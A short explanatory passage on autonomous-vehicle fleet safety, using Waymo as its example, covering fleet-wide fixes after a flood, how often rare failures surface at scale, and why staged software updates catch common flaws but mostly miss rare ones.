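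One advantage of a shared flaw is that the company can correct it in every vehicle. After the flood of 20 April, Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, which no authority can do with human drivers. Rare failures also show up quickly in a large fleet. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week by May 2026, so a failure that occurs once in a million trips would appear about every two weeks. But finding a failure does not guarantee a correction, and the first correction may not work, as the school bus and closed lane cases show.

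A company can limit the damage from a new flaw by installing each update in a small part of the fleet first. If Waymo started with 1% of its cars, they would make about 5,000 trips a week. A flaw that affects one trip in 1,000 would appear about five times in the first week, before the other 99% of the cars had the update. A flaw that affects one trip in a million would take nearly four years to appear once, and no company waits that long between updates. A staged release therefore protects the public from common flaws, but rare ones will mostly appear after the whole fleet has the update, when everyone in or near the cars is exposed to them.
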